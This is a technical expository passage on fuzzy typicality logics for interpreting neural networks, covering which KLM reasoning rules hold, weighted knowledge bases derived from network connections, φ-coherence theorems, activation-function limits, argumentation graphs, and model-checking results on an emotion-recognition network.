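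Rounding can make the choice of t-norm matter less. If we round the activations to fifths before combining them, b and c tie under both the minimum and the Łukasiewicz t-norm.

### Which rules of reasoning still hold

For typicality inclusions, the basic rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor are:

- *Reflexivity*: typical Cs are Cs.
- *Left logical equivalence*: if A and B are logically equivalent, whatever holds of typical As holds of typical Bs.
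- *Right weakening*: if typical As are Cs, and being a C logically implies being a D, then typical As are Ds.
- *And*: if typical As are Cs and typical As are Ds, then typical As are both C and D.
- *Or*: if typical As are Cs and typical Bs are Cs, then typical instances of "A or B" are Cs.
- *Cautious monotonicity*: if typical As are Cs and typical As are Ds, then typical instances of "A and D" are Cs.

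With degrees, we also have to decide when "typical Cs are Ds" counts as true. The strictest option requires degree 1. Giordano and Theseider Dupré call this 1-entailment when the statement has degree 1 in every model of a knowledge base (a collection of rules and facts). In k-entailment, the degree must be at least k in every model. *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (Giordano, 2021) studied the crisp operator and also considered a very weak option, which accepts any degree above 0.

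| Version of T | "And" and "or" | Required degree | Rules that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued, Pareto merging | ordinary | none (true or false) | none |
| Crisp | Gödel | 1 | reflexivity |
| Crisp | Gödel | above 0 | cautious monotonicity |
| Crisp | product or Łukasiewicz | 1 | reflexivity, or |
| Graded | Gödel | 1 | none |
| Graded | Gödel | at least k | cautious monotonicity |
| Graded | product or Łukasiewicz | 1 | and, or, cautious monotonicity |

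Giordano and Theseider Dupré moved to a graded operator because the crisp one fails reflexivity. With the crisp operator, a belongs to T(H1) to degree 1 but to H1 only to degree 0.9, so "typical H1s are H1s" is not fully true. With the graded operator, both degrees are 0.9, so the inclusion has degree 1.

The "and" rule fails in product and Łukasiewicz logic because combining two degrees can give a result lower than either. The typical instance of O is c, which belongs to O to degree 0.786 and to H2 to degree 0.9. "Typical Os are H2s" and "typical Os are Os" therefore both have degree 1, but "typical Os are both H2 and O" has degree 0.9 in either logic.

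The "or" rule fails for a similar reason. Łukasiewicz logic adds the degrees and caps the sum at 1, so a, b and c all belong to "H1 or H2" to degree 1. This makes b a typical instance of "H1 or H2", but b is typical of neither H1 nor H2, so the premises don't constrain it. This can't happen in Gödel logic, because a typical instance of "A or B" is always typical of A or of B.

Cautious monotonicity fails when the required degree, k, is too low to keep the same stimulus ranked highest in the combined concept. Suppose k is 0.3 and we add a unit H3 with an activation of 0.9 on a and 0 on b. Typical H1s are H2s to degree 0.3 and H3s to degree 1, so both premises hold. But if "and" is computed as the minimum, the typical instance of "H1 and H2" is b, which isn't an H3 at all. This can't happen in Gödel logic when the required degree is 1, because the typical As then belong to D at least as strongly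 as to A, so they still have the highest degree of membership in "A and D".

The 2024 article lists only "and" and "or" as failures for the product and Łukasiewicz, but cautious monotonicity fails too, as a small example shows. Suppose x has degree 0.6 in each of A, C and D, while y has degree 0.5 in A, 0 in C and 1 in D. The typical A is x, so the premises that typical As are Cs and that typical As are Ds both hold to degree 1. But for "A and D", x gets 0.36 under the product and 0.2 under Łukasiewicz, while y gets 0.5 under both, so the typical instance is y, which is not a C.

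#### Rational monotonicity

A stronger rule, *rational monotonicity*, holds in Lehmann and Magidor's ranked models: if typical As are Cs, and it is not the case that typical As are non-Bs, then typical instances of "A and B" are Cs. Every unit gives a ranked ordering, so one might expect the rule to hold here. It doesn't, even in Gödel logic, and Giordano and Theseider Dupré prove this with a counterexample of two elements:

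| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| z | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The typical A is x. Since x is a C to a higher degree than it is an A, "typical As are Cs" has degree 1. "Typical As are non-Bs" has a degree below 1 (0.7 if the degree of "not B" is 1 minus that of B). By the rule, typical instances of "A and B" should then be Cs. But taking the minimum of the degrees in A and B gives x a degree of 0.3 in "A and B" and z a degree of 0.5, so the typical instance is now z and the conclusion has degree only 0.4. Here "A and B" has its own ordering, whereas a ranked model uses the same ordering for it as for A.

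Pareto merging uses a single ordering, but that ordering need not be ranked. When the domain includes e, a is preferred to d, but there is no preference between e and either of them. This violates modularity, the property that rational monotonicity depends on.

This loss is probably not very serious for checking a given network, because one can compute the degree of each inclusion directly without deriving it from others. It matters more for entailment, because one cannot safely draw inferences using a rule that fails. Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2024), in *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics*, prove that the six basic rules also hold for 1-entailment in a version of Gödel logic without descriptions of individual objects. They add that logicians still debate whether such rules are desirable, and that the answer may depend on the kind of reasoning.

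Even when all six rules hold, many everyday conclusions don't follow from them. For example, one would like to infer from "typical birds fly" that typical yellow birds fly, because colour has nothing to do with flying. Entailment with the graded operator does not allow this inference without further assumptions, since some model may contain a yellow bird that can't fly.

### Membership and typicality

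Another objection, from the psychology of concepts, is that the graded logic uses a single number for both degree of membership and typicality. Hampton and Jönsson write in *Typicality and Compositionality* that robins and ostriches are both "indisputably birds", but that robins are more typical. Osherson and Smith (1997), in *On typicality and vagueness*, and Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, argue from such examples that degree of membership and typicality are different.

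This causes a problem when someone adds ordinary knowledge to the logic. Suppose we require that all penguins are birds, written Penguin ⊑ Bird with degree 1. In Gödel logic, every animal must then be a bird to at least the degree that it is a penguin. An animal that is a penguin with degree 1 is therefore also a bird with degree 1, which makes it one of the most typical birds. It does not fly, so "typical birds fly" has degree 0.

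In a worked example, the 2024 article treats "penguins are birds" as a rule with exceptions, and a penguin-like animal named Opus is a bird only to degree 0.8. That number is reasonable as a measure of how typical a bird Opus is, but strange as a measure of whether Opus is a bird at all. Giordano acknowledges this conflict in a footnote, saying that the rule about penguins would be too strong if degree of membership means degree of typicality.

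This doesn't matter for a concept like C₁₇, which is just a unit's activations, until someone names the unit Bird and expects it to obey the rules people accept about birds.

#### The pet fish

Compound concepts raise a second problem, and Hampton (2017) discusses the standard example, the pet fish. A guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Osherson and Smith argued in 1981 that fuzzy logic inevitably gives some compound concepts the wrong meaning.

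Suppose a guppy is a pet to degree 0.5 and a fish to degree 0.6. A function that combines degrees must leave any degree unchanged when the other is 1, and lowering an input must never raise the result. The degree of "pet and fish" therefore can't be higher than the degree of "pet", so no such function can make the guppy a pet fish to a degree above 0.5.

The logic gives better results for the ranking than for the degree. Suppose a dog is a pet to degree 0.95 and a fish to degree 0, and a salmon is a pet to degree 0.05 and a fish to degree 0.9. All three combination functions then rank the guppy first, correctly making it the typical pet fish. But suppose a trout kept in a pond is a pet to degree 0.55 and a fish to degree 0.85. The trout scores higher than the guppy on both concepts, so no combination function can rank the guppy above it, even if everyone considers the guppy the better pet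 fish.

In *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore draw a much broader conclusion: concepts can't be prototypes at all, because the prototype of a compound does not follow from the prototypes of its parts. This objection is serious for a theory of human thought but less damaging here, because Giordano and Theseider Dupré only describe what a network does. A network trained to recognise pet fish can have an output unit for them with its own ordering, and that ordering need not match the one for "pet and fish".

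#### Replies

Hampton (2007) argues that similarity to a prototype can account for both membership and typicality. Membership rises steeply around a threshold and then levels off, while typicality can continue to increase. A sigmoid unit behaves similarly. If the weighted total of a unit for "bird" is 5 for a penguin and 9 for a robin, its activations are about 0.993 and 0.9999. The unit assigns both animals almost full membership but still ranks the robin higher.

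This reply works as long as the two orderings don't conflict. A bat flies and is about the size of a small bird, so a unit that responds to those features may rank bats above penguins. If it does, no threshold on its activation can include penguins while excluding bats.

Kamp and Partee blame fuzzy logic for many of the problems with compounds and propose replacing it with supervaluations. Under this approach, a statement is true if it holds for every acceptable way of drawing a sharp boundary around a vague concept. Wherever the boundary lies, someone on the borderline of being old is never both old and not old, so "old and not old" is false, whereas the minimum gave it a degree of 0.5.

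The same idea helps explain why the three combination functions give different values. Suppose we draw a cut-off for each unit at random between 0 and 1, and define the degree of "H1 and H2" as the probability that a stimulus exceeds both. If the two units always share the same cut-off, this probability is the minimum of the two activations. If the cut-offs are independent, it is the product. If they always add up to 1, so that a strict cut-off for one unit goes with a lenient one for the other, it is the Łukasiewicz value. Choosing a function therefore means assuming how the boundaries of the two concepts vary together, and the activations contain no information about that.

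A more direct solution is to give each concept two orderings, one for membership and one for typicality, as the logician Michael Freund does in his *ordered models* of concepts. A penguin can then rank at the top for membership and near the bottom for typicality. Giordano and Theseider Dupré describe their approach as in some respects a simplification of Freund's, because it has only one ordering per concept, derived from the degrees of membership. This suits networks, since a unit has one activation for each stimulus and it isn't obvious where a second ordering would come from.

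Their two-valued version already separates the two notions, because the set of members does not determine the ordering. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* is also two-valued and attaches preference relations to selected statements.

Alviano and colleagues also define preference relations independently of degrees in a graded logic, and offer two conditions for linking them. Under *coherence*, one case ranks above another exactly when its degree is higher, as with a unit's activations. Under the weaker condition of *faithfulness*, a higher degree guarantees a higher rank, but cases with equal degrees may also differ in rank. For example, a robin and a penguin can both be birds to degree 1, with the robin ranked above the penguin. Faithfulness could be useful for network units whose activation is capped at 1. Weighted totals of 1.2 and 3 would both produce an activation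 of 1, but the totals could still be used to rank the two cases.

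## The network rewritten as weighted rules

A table of activations shows how units respond to the chosen stimuli, but not the connections that produce those responses. In 2020, Giordano and Theseider Dupré represented each connection in the logic as a typicality inclusion with a numerical weight. They call a collection of these rules a *weighted knowledge base*. People can also write one by hand.

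### Rules with weights

In the 2024 article, Giordano and Theseider Dupré and their co-authors use these rules about birds and penguins:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Typical birds fly | +20 |
| Typical birds have wings | +50 |
| Typical birds have feathers | +50 |
| Typical penguins are birds | +100 |
| Typical penguins fly | −70 |
| Typical penguins are black | +50 |

A positive weight marks a property as plausible for the concept, and a negative weight marks it as implausible. To find an animal's total weight for a concept, we multiply each rule's weight by the degree to which the animal has the property, and add up the results. If the rules for C are T(C) ⊑ D₁ to T(C) ⊑ Dₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ, the total for x is:

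W_C(x) = w₁D₁(x) + w₂D₂(x) + … + wₙDₙ(x)

The one exception is that if x belongs to C to degree 0, its total is −∞, which puts it below every member of C.

Suppose Reddy is a red bird that flies and has wings and feathers, all to degree 1. Opus has wings and feathers but does not fly, and is a bird to degree 0.8 and black to degree 0.8. Reddy ranks above Opus as a bird, with a total of 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 against 100. Opus ranks above Reddy as a penguin, with a total of 80 + 40 = 120 against 100 − 70 = 30.

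Earlier logicians also ranked cases by adding up numbers. Gabriele Kern-Isberner's method, for instance, adds penalty points to a case for each rule it breaks. Giordano and Theseider Dupré instead add up the weights of the rules a case satisfies, allow negative weights, and keep a separate sum for each concept.

The weights supply some of the assumptions that were missing for the yellow bird. No rule for Bird involves colour, so Reddy would have the same total if it were yellow. The weights also help with penguins' wings. Under *rational closure*, a standard way of drawing conclusions from rules with exceptions, penguins are unusual birds because they don't fly, so they don't inherit any of birds' other typical properties, such as wings. With weights, Opus's wings count towards being a bird, which in turn counts towards being a penguin. The 2024 article describes both effects informally,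 by comparing individual animals.

### From connections to rules

Suppose unit j feeds unit k through a connection with weight w. The translation adds this rule:

T(Cₖ) ⊑ Cⱼ, with weight w

For a bias b, we can add the rule T(Cₖ) ⊑ ⊤ with weight b, where ⊤ is the concept to which everything belongs to degree 1. Giordano and Theseider Dupré don't write out this rule, but they treat the bias as a connection from an extra input that is always 1, which is equivalent. The size of one of their knowledge bases supports this reading. The network has 17 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 25 units. With one output unit, that makes 2,125 connections and 76 biases, which add up to the 2,201 rules they report.

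The output unit O from the four-stimulus example has two rules, T(O) ⊑ H1 and T(O) ⊑ H2, each with weight 1. Stimulus c has activations of 0.4 on H1 and 0.9 on H2, so its total for O is 1.3. This is also the sum that O computes before it applies the sigmoid. The two always agree, because the degree Cⱼ(x) is the activation yⱼ(x) and the rules have the same weights as the connections:

Wₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼCⱼ(x) + bₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼyⱼ(x) + bₖ

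Input units have no incoming connections, so they get no rules. Following the rules from one concept to the next always ends at the inputs in a layered network, but can lead back to the starting concept in a network with loops.

The rules go in the opposite direction to the signal. If a unit for fur feeds into a unit for dogs, activation passes from fur to dogs, but the rule is "typical dogs have fur".

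### Three ways for degrees to fit the rules

Each concept now has two rankings of the stimuli, one by degree of membership and one by total weight. Three conditions demand different amounts of agreement between them:

- *Faithful*: if x has a higher degree than y, then x also has a higher total.
- *Coherent*: x has a higher degree than y exactly when x has a higher total.
- *φ-coherent*: the degree of x is φ(total of x), where φ is a fixed function with values between 0 and 1.

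A faithful model of a weighted knowledge base is a set of things, each with a degree for every concept, that meets the faithfulness condition for every concept with weighted rules. It must also satisfy any strict rules and facts in the knowledge base. Coherent and φ-coherent models are defined the same way, with their own conditions in place of faithfulness. The faithfulness and coherence conditions are those from the end of the previous section, except that the total now determines the ordering.

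*From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back* (Giordano, 2021) introduced φ-coherence, where φ is a unit's activation function and can differ between concepts. φ-coherence uses the plain sum for everything in the domain, without the exception for degree 0.

Reddy and Opus show how the conditions differ. Their totals as penguins are 30 and 120. Let φ divide the total by 150 and cut the result off at 0 and 1, and suppose Opus is a penguin to degree 0.8. Whether the conditions hold for Penguin then depends on Reddy's degree:

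| Reddy's degree as a penguin | Faithful | Coherent | φ-coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| 0.9 | no | no | no |

If Reddy's value is 0.9, Reddy ranks above Opus despite having a lower total. At 0.8, the two tie even though their totals differ, which only faithfulness allows. At 0.1, the order is correct, but the value should be 30/150 = 0.2.

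### Why a rule in the knowledge base can be false

The three conditions constrain only the totals, so they don't require any particular weighted rule to hold. Giordano and Theseider Dupré noted in 2020 that this distinguishes their two-valued version from other logics of typicality, where a model must satisfy every typicality inclusion in the knowledge base.

O's two rules have the same weight but hold to different degrees. The typical O is c, so in Gödel logic T(O) ⊑ H2 has degree 1 and T(O) ⊑ H1 has degree 0.4. A rule with a negative weight can be fully true. If Reddy is the only animal in the domain, Reddy is the typical penguin, so "typical penguins fly" has degree 1 despite its weight of −70.

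A weighted rule represents a connection in the network, whereas the degree of an inclusion is measured over a set of stimuli. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same notation. Even if a network's knowledge base contains T(Dog) ⊑ C₁₇ with a large positive weight, typical dogs may not activate unit 17. The unit may respond only to a few unusual dogs, or to nothing in the domain.

### The main theorem and its converse

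The main theorem of the 2024 article concerns any network whose activations lie between 0 and 1. It states that the graded interpretation of the network, over any finite domain of stimuli, is a φ-coherent model of the network's own rules. Every unit needs a concept name for this, not just the units of interest. The proof has three steps:

1. By construction, the degree Cⱼ(x) is unit j's activation on x.
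2. The rules have the same weights as the connections, so the total of x for Cₖ is unit k's weighted sum.
3. Unit k applies its activation function φₖ to that sum, and the result is Cₖ(x). So Cₖ(x) is φₖ of the total, as φ-coherence requires.

If no activation function ever decreases, the interpretation is also a faithful model. If every activation function strictly increases, it is a coherent one.

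For the converse, take any φ-coherent model of the rules, wherever it came from, and any element x in it. Read the degree Cⱼ(x) as the activation of unit j. The φ-coherence condition then becomes:

yₖ = φₖ(Σⱼ wₖⱼyⱼ + bₖ)

This holds for every unit with incoming connections, so each one already has the activation that its inputs produce. Such a pattern of activations is a *stationary state*, which doesn't change if the network computes its activations again. A layered network has exactly one stationary state for each input vector. We can therefore study all possible inputs with a *canonical* model, which contains every combination of degrees that occurs in any model of the rules. A statement that the rules entail is true for all inputs, not just those in a test set.

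Networks with loops are less straightforward. Suppose a sigmoid unit feeds itself with weight 8 and has a bias of −4. Its rules are T(C) ⊑ C with weight 8 and T(C) ⊑ ⊤ with weight −4. Its stationary states are the solutions of y = 1/(1 + e^(−(8y − 4))), which are about 0.021, 0.5 and 0.979. The state at 0.5 is unstable, since an activation of 0.51 becomes 0.52, then 0.54, and eventually 0.979. A real network would almost never remain at 0.5, but a φ-coherent model may include it. A statement can therefore fail to follow from the rules because of a state that the network does not reach in practice.

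Both proofs are short because the φ-coherence condition is the unit's equation in different notation. The theorems confirm that the translation loses nothing. Like the assignment of concepts, they apply equally to untrained networks. In practice, they let people use programs for reasoning with rules on a network, though the computation required depends on the network's size. People can also add their own rules to the same knowledge base, for example that nothing is both yellow and black.

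### Why the orderings are not enough

In 2020, Giordano and Theseider Dupré used only coherence and faithfulness, and they then called faithfulness *weak coherence*. They noted that coherence does not determine the activation functions. The same rules therefore fit every network with the same weights, whichever increasing functions its units use, provided the activations are above 0 and at most 1.

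A small change to the four-stimulus example shows how much this leaves open. Square H1's activations and leave everything else alone:

| Stimulus | H1 squared | H2 | Sum | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.81 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.752 |
| b | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.748 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.743 |
| d | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.552 |

H1 still ranks the stimuli a, b, c, d, H2 still ranks them c, b, a, d, and the weights into O are unchanged. But O's ordering has changed from c, b, a, d to a, b, c, d. Squaring lowers H1's activation by 0.09 on a and by 0.24 on c, so H1's gap between a and c grows from 0.5 to 0.65, which exceeds H2's gap of 0.6 in the other direction. We therefore can't work out a unit's ordering from only the weights into it and the orderings of the units that feed it.

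If H1 originally applied a sigmoid, squaring its activations is the same as replacing the sigmoid with its square, which is also increasing and stays between 0 and 1. Both networks are therefore coherent models of the same rules. In Gödel logic, however, "typical Os are H2s" has degree 1 in the original network and 0.3 in the altered one. Entailment requires a statement to hold in every model, so under coherence these rules can guarantee a degree of at most 0.3. The statements the rules entail are true of all the networks that share these weights, but they may be much weaker than what is true of the one we care about.

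φ-coherence closes this gap by fixing the activation functions. A sigmoid unit with an activation of 0.9 on stimulus a has a weighted sum of about 2.2 there. For that sum, φ-coherence requires H1(a) to be 0.9, so the altered network, with 0.81, is not a φ-coherent model of the original rules. In a layered network, the rules and the functions together determine every unit's activation for every input.

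### Networks with other activation functions

The main theorem requires each activation to lie between 0 and 1 and to depend only on the unit's own weighted sum. Sigmoid units meet both conditions, but many modern networks use units that do not. This table shows which conditions different units meet. "No" means that some stimuli can violate the condition.

| Activation function | φ-coherent | Faithful | Coherent |
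|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | yes | yes | yes |
| Step function (0 or 1) | yes | yes | no |
| ReLU | if rescaled | if rescaled | if rescaled |
| GELU | if shifted and rescaled | no | no |
| Softmax | no | no | no |

A step function gives the same activation, 1, for sums of 0.2 and 5, and coherence does not allow such a tie.

#### ReLU

ReLU satisfies coherence even though it gives every negative sum an activation of 0. When a stimulus has degree 0, the definition replaces its total with −∞, so stimuli with sums of −1 and −3 tie on both degree and total.

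The main difficulty is that ReLU has no upper limit. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel brightness is, each unit has a maximum activation M. We can divide the unit's incoming weights and bias by M and multiply its outgoing weights by M, which keeps its activation at or below 1 and leaves the rest of the network's behaviour unchanged. An output unit has no outgoing weights, so we read its activation on a new scale. After these changes, both the theorem and its converse apply.

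If the inputs are unbounded, we can choose M as the highest activation on a finite domain and cap the activation function at 1. The theorem then holds for that domain, but the converse describes the capped network, which can behave differently from the original on inputs outside it.

#### GELU

The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models, multiplies the sum z by the probability that a standard normal random variable is below z. Unlike the other functions so far, it is not monotone. A sum of −3 gives an activation of about −0.004, and a sum of −0.75 gives about −0.17, near the function's minimum. The stimulus with the lower sum has the higher activation, so faithfulness fails, and coherence fails with it.

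φ-coherence can still hold, because the main theorem does not require a monotone function. The activations first have to fit between 0 and 1. We can add 0.17 to each activation, divide by the highest value it can reach, and compensate in the weights and biases of the next layer. The same kind of adjustment works for the hyperbolic tangent.

The weights lose their everyday meaning with GELU because it is not monotone. A monotone function ensures that having more of a positively weighted property never makes a stimulus a worse example of the concept, if all else stays equal. GELU does not, since raising the sum from −3 to −0.75 lowers the activation. Reading a positive weight as "this property is plausible for typical members" is therefore misleading.

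#### Softmax, gates and attention

Networks that choose between categories often end in a softmax, which divides the exponential of each output unit's sum by the total of these exponentials over all the output units. Each activation therefore also depends on the other units' sums. Suppose a network has a cat unit and a dog unit, whose sums are 2 and 3 on one photograph and 1 and 0 on another. The cat unit's sum is higher on the first photograph than on the second, but its activation is 0.27 on the first and 0.73 on the second. A unit's softmax activation is not generally a function of its own sum alone, so even φ-coherence fails.

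One of the networks in the 2024 article ends in a softmax. The researchers test it only by model checking, which uses the recorded activations and does not depend on the theorem. For entailment, they use a different network that has a sigmoid in every layer.

Gated units multiply two activations, g and h. The pairs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both sum to 1, but their products are 0 and 0.25, so the plain sum does not determine the product. Unequal weights don't help, as similar counterexamples exist for them. We can get around this by allowing an "and" on the right-hand side of a rule. Giordano does so in an example where heat counts against jogging with weight −0.8, rain counts against it with weight −0.5, and the two together count in its favour with weight 0.2:

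- T(Jogging) ⊑ Hot, −0.8
- T(Jogging) ⊑ Rain, −0.5
- T(Jogging) ⊑ Hot ⊓ Rain, +0.2

If we compute "and" as the product, the rule T(C) ⊑ G ⊓ H with weight 1 gives exactly the total that a gated unit needs. For activations of 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4, whereas the minimum would give 0.5. However, we can then no longer use the three rules of reasoning that fail in product logic.

Attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on other words in a text, is even harder to translate into weighted rules. The network recomputes the strength of each link between words for every input, while a weighted rule has one fixed weight. Rules with "and" could express the multiplication, but the strengths come from a softmax, so one would have to add units for the exponentials and the division and give each a concept that corresponds to no unit in the original design. The 2024 article leaves open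 whether the translation extends to other kinds of network.

These limits do not affect the orderings themselves. Anyone can still rank stimuli by a GELU unit's activation or by an attention strength, and can check statements over a fixed set of stimuli once the values lie between 0 and 1. But there may be no set of rules that holds for every input.

### Arguments instead of units

Researchers in formal argumentation draw a debate as a graph in which each node is an argument and each arrow is a support or an attack. Giordano's 2021 paper treats a network as such a graph. Each unit is an argument, positive weights are supports, negative weights are attacks, and a unit's activation is the degree to which its argument is acceptable. Giordano notes that d'Avila Garcez, Gabbay and Lamb, and later Nico Potyka, had already connected networks with argumentation.

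A *labelling* assigns a degree to every argument. A φ-coherent labelling satisfies the same equations as a stationary state, so a graph with cycles can have several φ-coherent labellings for the same starting scores. The definitions of coherence and faithfulness change slightly, because they now compare two arguments within one labelling. In a network, this would mean comparing two units on the same stimulus instead of two stimuli on the same unit.

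Giordano acknowledges that this way of scoring arguments violates *neutrality*, the principle that an attack with weight 0 should make no difference. An argument that nobody supports or attacks keeps its initial score, say 0.9. If we add an attack with weight 0, the argument's total is 0, and a sigmoid turns that into a score of 0.5. This is not a problem for a network, since only input units take their values from outside, but it is a reason to doubt that the method suits human debates.

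The translation also works in reverse. If we take a finite set of labellings as the domain, each labelling serves as a stimulus. Each argument then defines a ranking of the labellings by how acceptable the argument is in each one, and we can ask whether one argument normally holds when another does.

In September 2025, Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré applied this to a graph of six arguments in *Conditionals and Temporal Conditionals for Gradual Argumentation*. Two of the arguments, A2 and A6, have freely chosen scores. If degrees are rounded to fifths, each score has six possible values, which gives 36 labellings. Rounding to ninths gives 100. An argument holds when its degree is above 2/5. A2 supports A3, which attacks A5, so A5 should tend to have a low degree when A2 has a high one. In the 36 labellings, A5 never holds when A2 has its highest degree, but it does hold in some of the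 other labellings where A2 holds. The statement with the typicality operator is therefore true, because it covers only the strongest cases of A2, while the strict statement covers all of them and is false. A true-or-false logic is enough here because the orderings preserve the information about strength that the threshold discards.

### Adding time

φ-coherence describes a network only once its activations have settled. In *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics*, Alviano and colleagues add operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", and give each concept a separate preference relation at each point in time. One of their examples is that typical professors always teach until they retire, to a degree of at least 0.7.

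Weighted rules can use these operators too. Suppose typical students attend classes (+50), eventually hold a degree (+30) and have a boss (−40). Two students both attend classes and will graduate, but only one has a boss. That student scores 40 and the other scores 80, so the other is more typical. If the other student later has a boss too while still attending classes, both score 40 and are equally typical.

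Alviano and colleagues suggest using the logic to study graphs whose weights change, for example while a network is learning. They also mention the behaviour of a network over time, but their rules do not directly fit a network that is still settling. If the units update in steps, a unit's activation depends on the other units' activations one step earlier, while the weighted rules compare degrees and totals at the same step. The "next" operator could probably fix this by making the rule for Cₖ apply to unit k's activation one step later.

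The 2025 paper by Alviano and colleagues adds time to its true-or-false logic as well, so one can check trends in an argument's strength. For the graded version, the 2024 paper left two questions to future work, namely when a program can decide whether a statement follows from the rules and how to extend the existing programs to rules about time.

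## Checking what a network has learned

Giordano, Theseider Dupré and their colleagues have two procedures for checking whether a statement such as "typical happy faces show a smile" is true of a trained network. *Model checking* tests the statement over a fixed set of stimuli, such as the test set. *Entailment* uses the network's weighted rules to test it over every possible input. Model checking is fast even for large networks, but entailment can take hours for a small one.

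### Model checking

To check whether T(C) ⊑ D holds to at least degree α, a program first runs the stimuli through the network and records the activations of the units that the statement mentions. In the 2024 journal article, Giordano and Theseider Dupré and their co-authors then take four steps, here in Gödel logic:

1. Compute each stimulus's degree of membership in C.
2. Keep only the typical Cs, which have the highest degree.
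3. Compute the degree to which each typical C belongs to D.
4. Accept the statement if every typical C belongs to D either to degree α or more, or at least as strongly as it belongs to C.

A typical C that fails step 4 is a counterexample. For the strict inclusion C ⊑ D, the program skips step 2 and tests every stimulus.

The number of steps needed to check a statement is polynomial in the number of stimuli and the length of the statement. Once the activations are available, it does not depend on the size of the network.

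### Entailment

Entailment has to cover inputs that nobody has collected. In some fuzzy description logics with infinitely many degrees, no program can decide every entailment question. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, therefore allow only the degrees 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and round each unit's activation to the nearest degree. They write the rules in answer set programming (ASP), in which the user states conditions and a general-purpose solver searches for solutions that meet them.

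Alviano and colleagues reduced the task to two steps in 2023:

1. Find the highest degree to which any possible input belongs to C. The solver tries degree 1 first, then the next degree down, and stops at the first one that some input reaches.
2. Search for an input that belongs to C to that degree and is a counterexample. If there is none, the statement follows from the rules.

In a layered network the inputs determine all other activations, so the solver searches over combinations of input values. With 17 inputs and six allowed degrees for each, there are 6¹⁷ combinations, or about 1.7 × 10¹³.

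Each search determines whether a solution exists that would be easy to verify once found, which makes it a problem in the class NP. With n + 1 degrees, the two steps need at most n + 1 of these searches. Alternatively, a program can run 2n searches in parallel, looking for counterexamples at every degree before it knows which degree is the highest. Because the searches can run in parallel, entailment is in P^NP[log], the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with a logarithmic number of NP questions.

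Alviano and colleagues also proved that entailment is *complete* for this class, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in it. Their proof starts with a list of logical conditions that may conflict. The problem is to decide whether the largest number of them that can hold together is even. They build a set of weighted rules with a concept Sat, whose degree is the share of conditions that hold, and a concept Even, whose degree is 1 if the number of conditions that hold is even and 0 otherwise. The typical Sats are the cases in which as many conditions as possible hold, so "Typical Sats are Even" follows from the rules exactly when the largest number is even.

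Some concepts in this construction feed into themselves, which doesn't happen in a layered network. But these loops only force certain degrees to be 0 or 1, and a strong connection from a separate input unit would do the same. The problem is therefore no easier for layered networks in the worst case. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

### What rounding can change

In the experiments on emotions, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2022) round values to fifths. They explain in *Towards a Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Explainability of Neural Network Models* that human coders rate the strength of a facial movement on a scale of five values, with absence of the movement as a sixth.

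Rounding can make a statement seem much less true than it is. In the earlier example with four stimuli, c is the only typical instance of the output unit O, and "typical Os are H2s" has degree 1. After rounding to fifths, a, b and c all belong to O to degree 0.8, so all three are typical. Stimulus a belongs to H2 only to degree 0.2, so the degree of the statement falls from 1 to 0.2.

Rounding can also hide a failure. If the only typical instance of C belongs to C to degree 0.89 and to D to degree 0.71, then the inclusion T(C) ⊑ D has degree 0.71. Both membership degrees round to 0.8, which raises the degree of the inclusion to 1.

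In model checking, one can run the network exactly and round the activations afterwards, so none is off by more than 0.1. Entailment rounds at every layer, and the errors can add up. Suppose a sigmoid unit has 25 incoming connections of weight 1, and rounding raises every incoming activation by 0.1. Its total input is then 2.5 too high, which can raise its activation from 0.22 to 0.78. Errors this large are unlikely, because some activations round up and others round down, but a statement that holds for the rounded network may still fail for the original. The 2024 article proves that the mismatch disappears as the number of degrees grows, but the proof doesn't give its size when activations are rounded to fifths.

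### Typical happy faces

The largest network in these experiments recognises emotions from facial movements. Work on it began with Bartoli's (2022) master's thesis at the University of Turin, *A typicality based interpretation of neural networks*. The 2024 article reports results with the graded typicality operator.

The researchers started from RAF-DB, a collection of almost 30,000 images of faces with emotion labels. They selected the 4,283 images whose only label was surprise, fear, happiness or anger. Some emotions were much more common than others, so they removed images from the larger groups and added altered copies to the smaller ones, which gave 5,975 images. The program OpenFace 2.0 then estimated the strength of 17 muscle movements in each face, and the researchers rescaled these estimates to resemble ratings by human coders. The network received only these 17 numbers as input.

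The network had three hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units, and one output for each emotion. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.744 out of 1. The researchers attribute this modest score partly to the quality of the data.

They used the 1,194 test images as the domain and took their statements from psychologists' findings on which movements accompany which emotions. This table gives the number of counterexamples at each required degree:

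| Typical faces for | Movements | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | Typical faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | inner brow raiser, outer brow raiser or upper lid raiser | 54 | 66 | 79 | 140 | 294 |
| Surprise | inner brow raiser, upper lid raiser, lip corner depressor, lip stretcher or jaw drop | 2 | 3 | 6 | 59 | 294 |
| Fear | inner brow raiser, outer brow raiser, brow lowerer or upper lid raiser | 7 | 9 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
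| Fear | the same four, lip stretcher or jaw drop | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 45 |
| Happiness | inner brow raiser, cheek raiser, lip corner puller or dimpler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 255 |
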